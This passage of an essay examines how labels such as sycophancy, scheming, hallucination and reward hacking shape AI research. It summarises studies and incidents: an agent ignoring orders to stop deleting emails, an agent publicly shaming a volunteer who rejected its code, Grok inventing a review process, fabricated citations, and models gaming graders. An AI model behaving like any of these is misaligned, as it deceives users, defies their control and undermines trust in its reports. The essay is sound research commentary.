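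Batzner and colleagues recommend a plainer term, such as "agreeableness bias", when nobody has asked human judges. Lim and Lee had already replaced "sycophancy" with that term between the August and October 2024 versions of a paper. Their change shows that a careful author can do without the word "sycophancy", but most of the field still uses it.

Nobody seems to have made a comparable audit of papers on scheming or reward hacking.

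### Counting scheming on social media

*Scheming in the wild*, from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London, comes closest to a count for scheming, though it counts incidents instead of papers. The researchers wanted evidence from ordinary use, partly because critics had called laboratory experiments on scheming contrived. Between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026, they collected 3,391,950 posts from X that mentioned AI, contained a word associated with scheming or with shock or fear, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation.

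The researchers then used a cheap language model to discard clearly irrelevant posts, which left 183,420. They used a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, to score the evidence in each remaining post and its screenshots from 0 to 9. A score of 5 meant that the evidence was clear and that an explanation related to scheming was more plausible than an ordinary one. Only 895 posts scored 5 or higher. Merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents, or about one for every 4,900 posts originally collected.

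To get there, they had to tell the model what scheming was not. Their instructions excluded or heavily marked down:

- ordinary errors and hallucinations, unless the falsehood appeared to serve a goal
- behaviour that a user had deliberately provoked
- refusals that the developer intended
- complaints about political bias
- role-play about conscious machines
- jokes and advertisements

The model had to assume an ordinary error in doubtful cases. This list is long because people use the same vocabulary in many other kinds of posts.

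The researchers were also careful to call the 698 incidents "scheming-related". They defined scheming as requiring both a misaligned goal and concealment, but an incident could qualify with only one of these. The dataset includes an incident in which an agent ignored repeated orders to stop deleting a user's emails but hid nothing. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, one scored 8 and none scored 9. In the incident that scored 8, a volunteer for matplotlib, a widely used software library, rejected an agent's code, and the agent published a blog post shaming the volunteer by name.

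The number of incidents rose almost fivefold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last. The number of posts that passed the first screening grew only by a factor of 1.7, so the rise in incidents doesn't simply reflect more talk about scheming. *Scheming in the wild* acknowledges that the rise could still reflect wider use of agents or users learning to post better screenshots, and that many of the most harmful incidents, such as deleted databases, may have been due to incompetence rather than scheming.

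The label may also have affected which incidents the researchers could find. Their search was more likely to find a user who wrote "Claude lied to me" than one who wrote "the export failed again", even if the same thing had happened to both. As words like "scheming" become more familiar, more people will describe failures in terms that such a search finds.

### One false claim, several labels

In one incident, Grok told a user for months that staff were reviewing the user's suggested edits to an online encyclopaedia. It supplied ticket numbers and promised answers within 48 to 72 hours, but no such review system existed. *Scheming in the wild* classes this as strategic deception. It mentions that Grok admitted to a "sustained misrepresentation" when the user confronted it, but a chatbot's confession is poor evidence of a strategy, as Grok's earlier apology on behalf of xAI had shown.

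Another researcher might well have called the same behaviour a hallucination. *Protective Capacity Hallucination* (Lee, 2026) extends that label to models that claim to be helping somebody in a way they cannot. For example, a model playing a flight attendant's assistant told a passenger with a burn that it would "gently fan your arm with my hand". In 13,600 test conversations with eight models, how often they made such claims depended heavily on the form of the conversation. Claude Sonnet 5 claimed powers it did not have in 1% of conversations when only the injured customer in a bar described a fight, but in 99% when both sides argued in the chat.

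The models made far fewer of these claims in conflicts between intimate partners, even when one partner had used a knife. When only the victim wrote, none of the eight models made such a claim, and they referred the victim to a crisis hotline in 76% to 100% of conversations. According to Lee, this is probably because developers have trained models to respond to domestic violence but not to bar fights. The remedy is for whoever gives a model a protective role to also state the limits of that role. So although "hallucination" seems to describe a fault in the model, the explanation lies in how developers trained it and what deployers wrote.

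Li and colleagues had already stretched "hallucination" to cover flattery. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) offer a mathematical reason for treating the two together. They imagine a model that can either flatter or be honest and that learns from whether people approve. Its one mistake is to assume that the probabilities of approval for flattery and for honesty must add up to 1, so if flattery wins approval with probability $\theta$, the model takes the probability for honesty to be $1-\theta$.

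Suppose people really approve of honest answers 80% of the time and flattering ones 60% of the time. A model that has been flattering them sees 60% approval, concludes that honesty would get only 40%, and continues to flatter. A model that has been honest sees 80%, concludes that flattery would get 20%, and stays honest. Either habit can last, although honesty earns more. Writing $p_H$ and $p_S$ for the true approval rates of honesty and sycophancy, Xu and colleagues prove that honesty is the only habit that can last if, and only if,

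$$p_H > 0.5 > p_S.$$

They then replace "flattering" with "fluent but false" and "honest" with "true", and every result carries over to hallucination.

The proof is sound, but the two models resemble each other because the researchers built them the same way, and they say this part of the work contains no new theorem. It shows that one mechanism could produce both failures, not that it usually does. For instance, Kalai and colleagues' result about birthdays applies to models that have not yet been trained on approval. Other researchers have found differences even within a single label. According to Ye and colleagues, Vennemeyer and others showed in 2025 that agreeing with users and praising them are separate inside a model, and that researchers can strengthen or weaken one without changing the other.

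### Tests and rewards as the cause

Kalai and colleagues argue that people should look for a cause of hallucination in influential general benchmarks, rather than in the hallucination tests to which the label may lead them. They examined ten such benchmarks, none named after hallucination. Nine mark every answer right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but under its marking scheme "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains a hallucination.

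A developer can cure a habit such as starting too many answers with "Certainly" by adding one test for it, because dropping the word costs nothing elsewhere. Hallucination is different, because the main benchmarks would outvote even a perfect hallucination test. Kalai and colleagues therefore want to change the marking of the existing tests. Each question would state a confidence level $t$. A correct answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0, and a wrong answer would cost

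$$\frac{t}{1-t} \text{ points.}$$

At $t = 0.75$ the penalty is 3 points (the paper gives 2, which does not match its formula). At 80% confidence, a model's expected score for answering is $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points, so it should answer. At 70% confidence, the expected score is $0.7 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$, so it should respond "I don't know". Several school and university entrance exams have used similar penalties.

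The OpenAI team's argument is the strongest case for thinking that a label has misdirected researchers, since it suggests that they have been building hallucination tests while tests of mathematics and programming were causing the harm. But the team put "hallucinate" in its own title, so the word did not stop them from noticing the problem. The more harmful analogy may be the one Ibrahim and Cheng mention, between a model and a student sitting an exam.

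Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, tested whether fabricated citations, usually called hallucinations, should be classed as reward hacking. The hypothesis is that developers reward answers that look well supported, and a fake citation looks as good as a real one to anyone who doesn't check. Naboulsi put 900 questions about law, science and medicine to 12 versions of openly available models, some only pretrained and others also post-trained. The rate of fabricated citations was 4.8% before post-training and 56.7% after it.

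Asking for citations made post-trained models fabricate much more often and the pretrained ones less often, and the two effects differed by 47.8 percentage points. However, a larger pretrained model, added later, did fabricate more when asked. Part of the effect remained when Naboulsi compared the request for citations with a request for an equally long answer. A simple scoring program based only on surface features, such as the number of citations, scored the post-trained answers higher 86% of the time.

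But Naboulsi had also predicted, before collecting any data, that post-training would increase fabrication most where the temptation was greatest, and that prediction was wrong. Post-trained models may simply be better at following instructions, so they supply sources when asked. The paper's answer to its question is "possibly, but not proven". Settling the question would take an experiment that changes the reward during training.

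Qi and colleagues ran similar training experiments, though not on citations. As Naboulsi describes their 2026 work, they trained a model on 80 tasks that they knew it could exploit, and it then misbehaved in situations very different from those tasks. It still scored as well behaved as before on most of their standard checks. Anthropic's 2025 experiment on reward hacking and sabotage had a similar result. "Reward hacking" is a useful label for this research because it directs attention to the tasks and rewards that developers choose. However, Qi and colleagues named one pattern in the model's reasoning "grader sycophancy", and found it in 27% of training episodes.

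The label can also lower a developer's benchmark score. According to Naboulsi, since August 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis has given zero to any attempt at one of its coding benchmarks that it flags as reward hacking, which includes finding the reference solution on the web. A programmer who looked up an answer at work would usually be praised for saving time, so whether looking one up counts as reward hacking depends largely on the rules of the test.

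### Whether the names attracted the research

Papers on each of the four failures have multiplied, but so have papers on AI safety and on AI generally. *Brainrot* (2026) counts about 600 AI safety papers at leading AI conferences in 2022, or 9% of the total, and more than 2,000 in 2025, or 12%. Safety papers more than tripled while the total grew about two and a half times, so a label whose papers tripled over those years only kept up with AI safety research as a whole.

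The topics of safety papers also changed. In 2020 more than half were about understanding models, according to *Whose Safety?* (2026), and by 2025 about a third were. Work on attacking, defending and controlling models rose from 18% to 60%, and the most theoretical research almost vanished. *Whose Safety?* attributes this to companies starting to release chat models, which researchers could attack and needed to defend, so an attractive name isn't needed to explain the change.

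The history of "hallucination" supports this explanation. Researchers had used the word since the 1980s without a field forming around it, and Narayanan Venkit and colleagues report that it became much more widely used when ChatGPT appeared. For sycophancy, the order is less clear. Academic interest began to climb in 2024, according to Ye and colleagues, before the largest peaks in public searches for the word in 2025 and 2026. The GPT-4o scandal therefore did not start the research. Researchers already had the name by then, but they also had the 2022 finding by Perez and colleagues that larger models were more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear, which was a good reason to study the problem under any name.

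A name can still suggest which theories to borrow. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) applies criminology to reward hacking because, it argues, nobody has a good theory of when models do it. The paper says it is borrowing ways of measuring behaviour, not claiming "that machines are offenders". Researchers would probably not have turned to criminology to explain "specification gaming", at least when the example was a robot arm flipping a Lego block, but the word "cheating" makes the connection easy to see. Criminology may prove useful, since criminologists study the pressures and opportunities that lead people to break rules, and developers control both for their models.

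There is less evidence about funding. The UK AI Security Institute's Challenge Fund paid for *Scheming in the wild*, including a prototype system for monitoring such incidents. The fund's name contains none of the four labels, and one grant is not enough to tell whether the word "scheming" helped the application. The institute almost certainly knew about the objections to the word, because its own researchers wrote *Lessons from a Chimp*.
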